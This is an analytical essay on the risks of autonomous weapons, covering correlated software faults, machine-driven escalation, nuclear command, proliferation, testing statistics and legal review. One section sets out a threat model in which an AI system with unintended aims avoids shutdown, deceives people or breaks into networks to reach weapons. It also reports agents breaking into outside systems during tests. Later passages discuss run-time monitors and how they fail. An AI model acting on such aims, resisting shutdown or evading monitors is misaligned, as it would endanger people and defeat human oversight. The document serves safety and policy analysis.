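The most practical proposal for targeting is a second check. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a human. The school at Minab had its own website and was active on social media, so such a check could have found evidence that it was a school. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and an analyst spent half an hour on each, 25 analysts could review them all in an hour. The check would have to use sources other than the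 database that produced the target, or it would merely confirm the old entry. Commanders would also have to hold fire on the flagged sites until the analysts had finished.

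## How software errors become an international security problem

Bombing the wrong building kills people, but it rarely starts a war by itself. The risk of war is greater if many weapons have the same fault, if two rival states both rely on autonomous weapons, or if those weapons act faster than governments can talk to each other. Four ordinary properties of software add to this risk.

| Property of the software | Effect between states |
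|---|---|
| Every copy is identical | One fault can affect a whole fleet at once |
| It reacts in fractions of a second | Fighting can spread before leaders have spoken |
| Copying it costs almost nothing | Many states and armed groups can obtain it |
| A weapon's autonomy depends on code, not on visible parts | Inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons |

Judging the danger takes both computer scientists, who study the properties on the left, and scholars of international security, who study the effects on the right. A programmer may be able to estimate how often a patrol drone will mistake sun glare for a rocket flame, but not whether a rival government will believe that the resulting shot was an accident. A historian of Cold War crises can judge that better, but does not know how many drones might make the same mistake on the same afternoon.

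### One fault in a thousand weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, did much to connect the two fields. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly in most conditions and asks how much harm it could do when it fails, leaving law and ethics aside. He calls this the weapon's damage potential, which depends on its warhead, ammunition, reach and speed, and on how long people need to correct a failure. Because a flaw in one weapon probably exists in every other weapon of the same type, he wants armies to add up the damage potential of all the copies in use.

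Scharre compares several weapons that hunt radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has more opportunities to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If 50 such drones carried four missiles each and shared a fault, they could strike wrongly 200 times. If a person had to approve each shot, the first few mistakes might still happen, but the operators could then stop the attacks.

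Suppose an army sends out 1,000 weapons, each with a 0.001 probability of attacking a wrong target. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the weapons instead share one fault, which has a 0.001 probability of appearing and makes all 1,000 err when it does, the expected number is still 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
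|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of errors in the bad case | A handful | 1,000 |

The fleet with the shared fault will seem safer most of the time, because 999 out of 1,000 operations are error-free. A commander could easily take this as proof that the weapons are reliable. The averages also don't reflect the political consequences. A neighbouring state may accept an apology for one wrongful strike but would probably treat 1,000 at once as an attack.

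Real fleets fall somewhere between these two cases. If n weapons each err with probability p, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, the variance of the total number of errors is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically is from its average. For the 1,000 weapons, it is 1 when the errors are independent and about 32 when they are perfectly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in trials, raises it to 3.3.

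Scharre gives the example of eight piloted F-22 fighters whose computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. He also cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless.

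People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same one. This is a good argument for keeping soldiers involved, although he may overstate how independent they are of one another. They share training, orders and rumours, and the Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust their system. Those crews could still stop using it when something was clearly wrong, and Scharre points out that this kept two shootdowns of friendly aircraft from becoming many more.

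Identical weapons fail together only if they meet the same trigger. A fault that appears only in thick fog over snow might affect three weapons out of 1,000. An enemy can remove the protection that a rare trigger gives by supplying the trigger everywhere, for example by painting all its vehicles with a pattern that confuses the recognition model. The figure of 0.001 then no longer describes the risk, because an enemy who finds the fault can keep it secret until it would do the most harm.

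Armies could use different software in different weapons, but this offers limited protection because separately developed programs can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had independently written to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Similarly, a pattern that causes errors in one neural network often causes errors in others trained on similar data.

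### When automated forces meet

The most common analogy for fighting between machines comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 9 per cent, much of that within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. Markets were already nervous about news from Europe. In *Crash Cart*, the US regulator Chilton (2010) says that they went into shock when a firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion.

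According to the regulators' report, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price of the contract fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price steadied.

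Researchers have disputed how much the selling program contributed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market through automated orders, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Scharre takes the crash as a sign that an opponent may exploit an automatic system's predictable reactions, as well as trigger them by accident.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives a simpler example. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out their rules from the daily changes. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competing price, and the other at about 1.2706 times. Each rule made some sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. At that rate,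 a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in about 52 rounds.

The same arithmetic applies to two forces that answer each attack with one of their own. If side A replies with *a* times the force it has just met, and side B with *b* times, a full exchange multiplies the violence by *ab*, so the fighting grows whenever *ab* is above 1. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.9, the product is 1.08, and the violence doubles in nine exchanges even though B always replies with less force than it received. The two governments have nine days to talk before the violence doubles if officers on both sides need a day for each exchange, but only 18 seconds if software needs two seconds. Neither government knows the other's multiplier, so neither can calculate in advance whether the fighting will grow.

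A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone and cancel trades afterwards, but no authority can stop two hostile fleets or reverse the deaths they cause. Fighting does have physical limits that price movements lack, because weapons have to travel to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. Two swarms might destroy each other in a minute, leaving nothing to fight with until someone sent more.

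Governments can also choose not to respond to the loss of a machine. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A brief clash between machines therefore seems more likely than the "flash wars" that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the fears in this literature.

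Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, are most worried about swarms that face each other at close range during a crisis. A swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can act, so its owner has a reason to let it evade or counter-attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight, a sudden movement or a malfunction could then start the shooting. They add that nobody can rehearse such an encounter, because the rival's software is secret. Swarms may also tempt a government to strike first, since they are cheap, hard to stop and put few of its own soldiers at risk. They accept that machines can only escalate against each other in this way if both sides have swarms.

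They go too far when they conclude that the interaction of autonomous swarms would simply be unpredictable. An army can let its swarm evade but not fire without an order, which rules out an automatic counter-attack as long as that restriction works, though the army would have to accept that it might lose the swarm. Scharre identifies a related choice about patrols. Launching Harpy is already a decision to use force, because it cannot return. An armed drone that can return might patrol a border in peacetime, and if it is allowed to choose its own targets, it might also make the decision to begin hostilities.

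In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a wargame with automated forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The researchers suggest that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

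The exploratory game shows a practical difficulty with signalling through software settings, because a rival can see an aircraft carrier approach but usually has to take someone's word for how much autonomy a drone has. One game cannot show how often such escalation would happen in a real crisis. In language-model wargames, even the cause of escalation is uncertain, as League and Dawson (2026) acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* after running a crisis with AI players.

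### Petrov and nuclear command

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him and the system was new. Soviet satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

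Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." A programmer could have told it to ignore attacks with fewer than 20 missiles, but only if they had anticipated this case. An enemy who learned of the rule could then have sent 19. Petrov used knowledge about American strategy that was not in the satellite data, and he needed no written rule to apply it.

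The incident is weaker evidence for human judgement than people often assume. Petrov later put the odds of a false alarm at about even. He thought his civilian training had helped, and that colleagues used to following orders might have passed the warning on. Scharre notes that nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with such a report. The story is famous because Petrov guessed correctly, and a single case does not show how often other officers would do the same.

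Altmann and Sauer put more weight on how much time people have to check a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union both received several false warnings, including one from a training tape that someone had fed into an American warning system. People had time to check these warnings because bombers needed hours to arrive and long-range missiles took up to half an hour. Putting a person in charge would help much less if that person had only two seconds to check.

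On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The American and Chinese statement is a political declaration that does not legally bind either country. It does not define human control or provide for inspections, and Russia did not take part.

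Its wording also covers only the final decision. The 1983 warning system would have complied, since it gave people false information but left the decision to them. A language model that summarised intelligence for a president could likewise give false information while leaving the decision to the president. Governments could narrow this gap by requiring a separate source, such as radar, to confirm a warning before anyone presents it as an attack.

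Some strategists defend more automation in nuclear retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would remain possible even after his death. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own, arguing that new missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. The argument about deterrence is serious, but such a system would replace the risk of a hurried president with the risk of a shared fault in software that can start a nuclear war.

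Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, describes Sea Hunter, a 132-foot American ship built to hunt submarines for months without a crew. It reports what it finds to people on shore, but Klare imagines groups of later ships that attack by themselves. If Russia or China believed that such a group was about to destroy its missile submarines, it might feel pressure to fire the missiles before losing them. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that the perception of this threat is enough to cause instability. Submarines are still difficult to find, so the danger depends partly on progress in sensors, but a government that cannot measure its rival's progress may assume that its own submarines can be found.

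### Cheap copies and the researchers' letters

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 3,000 of them signed it, according to the Arms Control Association. They compared the importance of these weapons with that of gunpowder and nuclear arms. They mainly feared an arms race that would make autonomous weapons cheap and common enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. In August 2017, the heads of 116 AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the parties to the CCW. They warned that wars could grow larger and move faster than people can comprehend, and asked governments to find a way to prevent this.

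The signatures show how widely the worry is shared but do not prove that it is correct, and many signatories were experts on algorithms rather than war. Their point about copying, however, is within their expertise. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industry to produce. A recognition model with 10 million parameters of four bytes each takes up only 40 megabytes, so a thief or an ally can copy it in seconds, even though training it may be expensive.

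Altmann and Sauer expected civilian products to supply most of the other parts. The price of laser sensors for self-driving cars, for example, had already fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Harpy was once the main loitering munition in service. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, count at least 24 models in 16 countries. They consider it futile to try to stop the spread of these weapons by restricting AI hardware and software.

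Anyone who copies the software still needs an airframe, explosives and people who can use them. The software may also fail in places unlike those in its training data. This makes it less useful to a professional army but does little to deter a group that does not care whom it hits. Altmann and Sauer therefore expect crude autonomous weapons to spread more easily than reliable ones.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons could lead to more wars even without making mistakes. They assume, optimistically, that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers do. A government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people and faces less opposition at home, so it may go to war more often. If the machines halved the deaths in each war but the number of wars tripled, total deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Better weapons would strengthen this effect, so improving the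 software would not remove it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite enormous losses, so fear of casualties does not restrain every government. The effect is probably larger in democracies, and in small interventions that voters would otherwise not support.

### Would restraint invite attack?

The most important objection to keeping lethal decisions under human control is that a rival might not do the same. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who warned in 2016 that other countries would be less constrained and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not follow. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, said that year that competition with a country more willing to delegate these decisions to machines might force the United States to reconsider its own limits.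 But General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, argued in 2017 for keeping humans involved in lethal decisions.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a country values the situation at 3 if both sides hold back, at 1 if both field autonomous weapons, and at 0 if only its rival does. Let g be the value of being the only side with the weapons, and p the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

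3p > gp + (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1/(4 − g) when g is below 4.

| Value of being the only side with the weapons | Hold back if the chance that the rival does so exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 3 or more | Never |

Kendall's argument is strongest if g is high, because fielding the weapons is then best whatever the rival does. Scharre's work on accidents suggests that g may be lower than it looks, because a fleet that could turn on its own side is a doubtful advantage. If both governments believed this, each would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. But p is close to zero for a country already under attack. Ukraine would gain nothing by giving up self-guiding drones while Russian jammers bring down its other drones.

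The two sides may also race because they misjudge each other. Klare fears that states will field autonomous weapons before they know the weapons' limits, to match progress that a rival may not have made. Believing reports of a rival's advance lowers p, which makes building the weapons seem prudent, and building them produces new reports for the rival to worry about.

Inspections raised p for nuclear missiles because inspectors could count the missiles and launchers. Altmann and Sauer explain why inspections do not work for autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for permission to attack and one that does not may look identical and may differ only by one ticked box in a menu. No state would let a rival examine its weapons software. Even if one did, its engineers could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

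Altmann and Sauer propose checking records after an attack instead. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely stores its sensor data and all communication with its operators. If one state suspected another of an illegal autonomous attack, it could demand the records, which would go to an international body in encrypted form. This could work for a ship or a drone that returns. A single-use drone cannot transmit its records while it is being jammed, and it destroys the box when it hits the target, so the method works least well for the weapons that armies have most reason to make autonomous.

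States sometimes keep promises that nobody can verify, such as the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, but those lasers offered little advantage over other weapons. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty against such weapons. Unverifiable promises are therefore more believable when breaking them would bring little advantage.

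### Could a system with unintended aims gain weapons?

Some researchers fear that an AI system could use weapons for aims that no government or terrorist gave it. For this to happen, several things would all have to be true:

- Training gives the system an aim that its makers did not intend.
- The system can pursue that aim through long plans in the real world.
- Using force, or preventing people from switching the system off, would serve the aim.
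- The system can reach weapons through a connection people gave it, by breaking into a network, or by deceiving someone.
- People do not notice and stop it in time.

If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent, and at 10 per cent each, it is one in 100,000. People who differ moderately on each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion. Nobody has measured these chances, and the calculation covers only this route to disaster.

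Using force or protecting itself could help a system achieve many different unintended aims. A system usually cannot complete a task after someone switches it off, and money, computing power and influence help with many different tasks. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simplified environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. But the theorem is about optimal policies, which training does not reliably produce.

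The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio are among the best-known people who take this danger seriously. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) trace it to faulty objectives and to training that teaches the wrong aim. They add that competition pushes developers to release systems before testing them properly. They discuss autonomous weapons separately, as misuse by people, but note that most real cases would have several causes.

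The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that a system prone to pursuing its instructions in disastrous ways would fail at smaller tasks long before anyone gave it real power. That expectation is reasonable in ordinary business, but military competition could weaken it, because an army that fears defeat may give power to a system it would otherwise have rejected. Chin and colleagues object instead that writers often assume losing control of an AI system means losing control of what happens in the world, but seldom explain how one leads to the other.

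Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that advanced AI may become dangerous in this way, but they consider the political effects of autonomous weapons a nearer-term problem that requires fewer assumptions, since the weapons don't have to be superhuman to make a government more willing to go to war.

The experiments with game-playing policies and language models support the first premise more strongly than the others. The agents that broke into outside systems during tests are some evidence for the fourth, though people had given them their task and initial computer access. Nobody has publicly documented an agent that tried to obtain weapons or kept a hidden aim of its own through months of ordinary use. This is only weak reassurance about future systems, which will be able to carry out longer plans.

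The argument applies to general-purpose agents, particularly if armies connect them to the networks that carry orders and targeting data, but not to the recognition model in a drone, which cannot plan to acquire a second drone. An agent on such a network might not need to fire anything itself. Nuclear launches require people to take physical steps, so deceiving them with false information, like the warning Petrov received, would probably be easier than taking control of the missiles.

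Armed forces can reduce this risk without first agreeing on how large it is. They can keep weapons off the networks that agents use, and wire the release mechanism through a manual switch that software cannot operate. The switch protects against programming errors, foreign hackers and agents with unintended aims. It is practical on a ship or at a missile base, where a crew member can stand beside it. On a long-range drone, a person would have to close the switch before take-off, perhaps hours before the drone reaches its target.

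## What testing can and cannot show about a learning weapon

A crew member who arms a drone before take-off, hours before it finds a target, has to trust earlier test results. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions as close to combat as possible. Operational testing matters more, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American campaign group POGO, because a weapon can meet every specification and still be useless in a fight. Lawyers review the weapon separately, and officials then decide whether to field it.

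Engineers can use physics to predict how a conventional weapon will behave between tested conditions. A fuze that works at −40 and 50 degrees will almost certainly work at 10, because its materials change gradually with temperature. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust a learned model on an image that falls between two it was tested on. It may recognise a lorry in sunshine and in rain, but fail when a wet road reflects the sun. Engineers also can't read the model's rule from its parameters, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

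The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, including against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing only at objects, such as incoming missiles, need the tests but not this senior review. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence and makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds.

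### The rule of three

Suppose that a weapon attacks something it should not in a fraction p of its engagements, and that testers run n independent trials. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − p)^n. The testers want to know how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5 per cent. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

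p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983 as a way to judge treatments that had not yet harmed anyone. The last column of the table assumes ten live trials a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
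| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test run with no failures, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a weapon that fails once needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years.

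Engineers can open a new bridge without first sending 30,000 lorries over it, because they have a theory of steel that predicts how the bridge will bear the next lorry. There is very little such theory for learned models, so the evidence of how they will behave has to come mostly from trials.

The rule also applies separately to each kind of case. If an ambulance appears in one of every 100 trials, then 30,000 clean trials include only 300 with ambulances, and the upper bound on how often the weapon would attack an ambulance is 1 in 100. Testers can include more ambulances, but only if they think to test for them.

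If their results are correlated, 30,000 trials can provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones. Suppose testers fly 300 runs at each of 100 sites, and results at the same site have a correlation of 0.1 because the light, soil and vehicles are alike. By the formula for correlated errors in a fleet, the variance is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9 times what it would be for independent trials. The 30,000 runs then provide about as much evidence as 970 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 320. Thousands of video frames from one flight provide even less evidence.

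### Why the trials must resemble combat

A clean run limits the failure rate only under the conditions of the trials. Let u be the share of combat engagements that involve something the trials lacked. If the weapon fails at a rate of p_test in familiar conditions and p_new in unfamiliar ones, its overall rate is

(1 − u) × p_test + u × p_new

Suppose that the error rate in testing, p_test, is 1 in 10,000, that the share of engagements involving something new, u, is 5 per cent, and that the weapon gets a fifth of those wrong. The overall error rate is then about 1 in 100, a hundred times the rate in testing, and almost all the errors come from the new situations. More trials of the old kind would reduce only the errors in familiar situations. This is another example of distribution shift, and in war the enemy partly controls how often the weapon meets something new.

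Testers need a team to play the enemy, free to jam, paint, hide and build decoys. Even then, the tests cover only the tactics that the testers and this team can imagine.

### Why retraining weakens old evidence

Ordinary software can be divided into separate parts, so a programmer who changes the radio menu can often show that the change can't affect the fuze. A neural network isn't divided this way. Training it to stop confusing tractors with tanks adjusts parameters that also help it recognise ambulances. Suppose the old version misclassified 50 of 1,000 test objects, and the new one corrects 40 of those mistakes but makes 20 new ones. The total falls from 50 to 30, but 20 of the remaining mistakes involve objects that the old version classified correctly, so they didn't appear in its test results.

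The old trials need not be worthless. If the new version fails, then either the old version would have failed too or the two versions behave differently in that case. So

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the versions differ

Engineers can easily measure how often the two versions disagree by running both on stored sensor recordings. If the old version has passed 30,000 trials and the two agree on 30,000 independent recordings, the new version's failure rate is at most about 2 in 10,000, with somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence because two bounds have to hold at once. If they differ on 0.5 per cent of recordings, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 200, unless someone checks each difference and finds that the new version was right. The method suits recognition models but works poorly for a policy that steers, because a different turn leads to a view that the recordings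 do not contain.

An army that retrains every month and can run ten live trials a day gets 300 trials per version, enough for a bound of 1 in 100. The directive requires testing of changes made after the first operational tests, and monitoring to determine when a new design or environment requires more testing. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining can change every parameter without changing the network's layout or purpose, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether that is a substantial difference.

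### What the remedies can do

A computer can simulate 30,000 engagements overnight and three million in a few months. But the bound from the rule of three then applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model dust, no number of runs will show what the weapon does in dust. A policy trained in a simulator may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, and tests in the same simulator will then count that flaw as good performance. Simulation is better for finding failures than for ruling them out, because testers can check a suspicious case on a real range.

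Adversarial testing means searching deliberately for inputs that make a model fail. It finds faults that random trials would miss for years, such as the weakness that let an encircling plan beat the Go program KataGo. When the search finds nothing, the model may still have faults. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner fully or partly broke seven of nine recently published defences against manipulated images, although the inventors had tested them. Tom Tseng and colleagues later tried to make Go programs resistant to the encircling attack. Some of their defences stopped the known version, but none withstood an attacker trained against it. Testers also can't count adversarial trials towards the 30,000, because they choose inputs that are difficult rather than typical.

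Formal verification replaces trials with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to experimental neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 simple units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that some of the networks never advise a turn in one direction in a defined set of encounters. For another property, the method produced a counterexample, which shows designers a specific input where the network violates the property.

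A camera picture has millions of inputs, and larger networks quickly become too difficult to verify. The deeper problem is that a proof needs a precise statement to prove. "The other aircraft is more than ten kilometres away" is precise enough, but nobody can write "this is an ambulance" as a condition on pixels. Engineers can prove that a slight change in brightness will not change the label of one particular photograph, but this does not prove that the label is right. Verification is most useful for the hand-written parts of a weapon, such as the code that blocks firing outside an approved area.

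A run-time monitor is a small, simple program that checks a learned program during use and overrides it if a limit is broken. The X-62A, a modified F-16 flown in dogfights by learned programs, has such monitors. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, its computers disconnect the learned program and return the controls to the safety pilot. Engineers have to show only that the monitor catches dangerous commands in time, and they can do this without understanding the learned program.

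Monitors can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If a policy gives a dangerous command in 1 per cent of engagements and the monitor independently misses 1 per cent of those commands, a dangerous command gets through once in 10,000 engagements. Testers can support each figure with 300 failure-free trials, giving the monitor a dangerous command in each of its trials, instead of running 30,000 trials of the whole system. This advantage is lost if the policy and the monitor fail together. For example, if a second model checks the first one's targets through the same camera, fog will probably cause both to make mistakes.

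A monitor can easily measure height, speed and distance, and an aircraft can usually fall back safely on level flight. A monitor against wrongful attacks would have to recognise civilians, and so would face the same recognition problem it was supposed to solve. Its fallback is to hold fire, which is safe for a drone over a road but not for the last interceptor on a ship under attack.

Limits on time and area instead reduce how many chances a weapon has to go wrong. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per vehicle it meets, a weapon that roams past 5,000 vehicles makes five wrongful attacks on average. One confined to a valley for an hour, where it meets 20 vehicles, makes an average of 0.02. A small area also lets commanders choose terrain like that of the trials. The directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area their commanders intend. If they can't, they must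 break off or get an operator's input. But a weapon has to track its position to stay inside a boundary, and an enemy who jams radio links usually jams satellite navigation too.

Explanation tools are meant to show what a model relied on, often as a heat map over the image, and they can expose a shortcut. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a program which seemed to recognise horses was often recognising a photographer's copyright tag, which appeared on many of the horse pictures. It had scored well in ordinary tests because the test pictures had the tag too. But a heat map can look sensible without reflecting how the model works. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of networks with random ones, and some popular tools still produced much the same maps. An explanation helps engineers decide what to test next, but it does not limit the failure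 rate.

### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". It does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Legal reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. This is quick for a rifle, because the person who fires it makes most of the legal judgements. In an autonomous weapon, some of those judgements are built into the software. The reviewers therefore need test results showing how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for military ones, in what conditions, and over how many trials.

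Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, defends a standard proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which a weapon needs no further human control during use if it is reasonably predictable that it will comply with the law. Hua argues that requiring a person to approve every attack could lead to more civilian deaths, if a machine that processes more data would make better choices. Hua would go further than Schuller and require designers to make compliance as predictable as they can, perhaps by training the weapon to minimise civilian harm.

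The argument is consistent, but it depends entirely on prediction, and "reasonably predictable" has no numerical threshold. A lawyer who thinks it means one wrongful attack in 10,000 needs evidence that hardly any programme could collect. Training a weapon to minimise civilian harm also requires a measure of harm that a machine can compute, which brings back the problem of the proxy reward. Hua assumes weapons that keep learning in use, when their behaviour is hardest to predict.

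A legal review covers the weapon as it was when the lawyers examined it. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews calls for a new one when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. For a weapon that learns in the field, this could mean a review after every mission. States could forbid such learning, or approve a range of changes in advance and have software reject anything outside it. Approving a range is practical for a setting such as maximum speed, but nobody knows how to define a range for a neural network's parameters that would keep the weapon lawful.

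The Pentagon is trying to speed up some reviews. On 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo about weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued it in November. The Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says lawyers should generally complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. The announcement also says the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

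Ten days may be enough to review a jammer or a net gun. The ten days start only when the information arrives, so the deadline need not shorten the tests. But it leaves lawyers little time to send a large test file back with questions. Whether retraining counts as a material change will again matter a great deal.

### American testing capacity in 2026

Congress set up the Pentagon's operational test office in the 1980s, after critics complained that weapons were less safe and effective than their makers claimed. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that it had 94 people at the time. Hegseth said a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

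The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, published its findings on 30 June 2026. The test office's authorised civilian positions had fallen from 126 to 30 and recovered to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that land warfare went from 19 positions in May 2025 to five in January 2026, while the cyber programme lost one of its ten. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. That still left nearly four programmes for each civilian position, up from about two.

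Two details matter particularly for learning weapons. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, and that the remaining staff told GAO they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track that lets the services skip the usual acquisition steps. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify one that had. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation.

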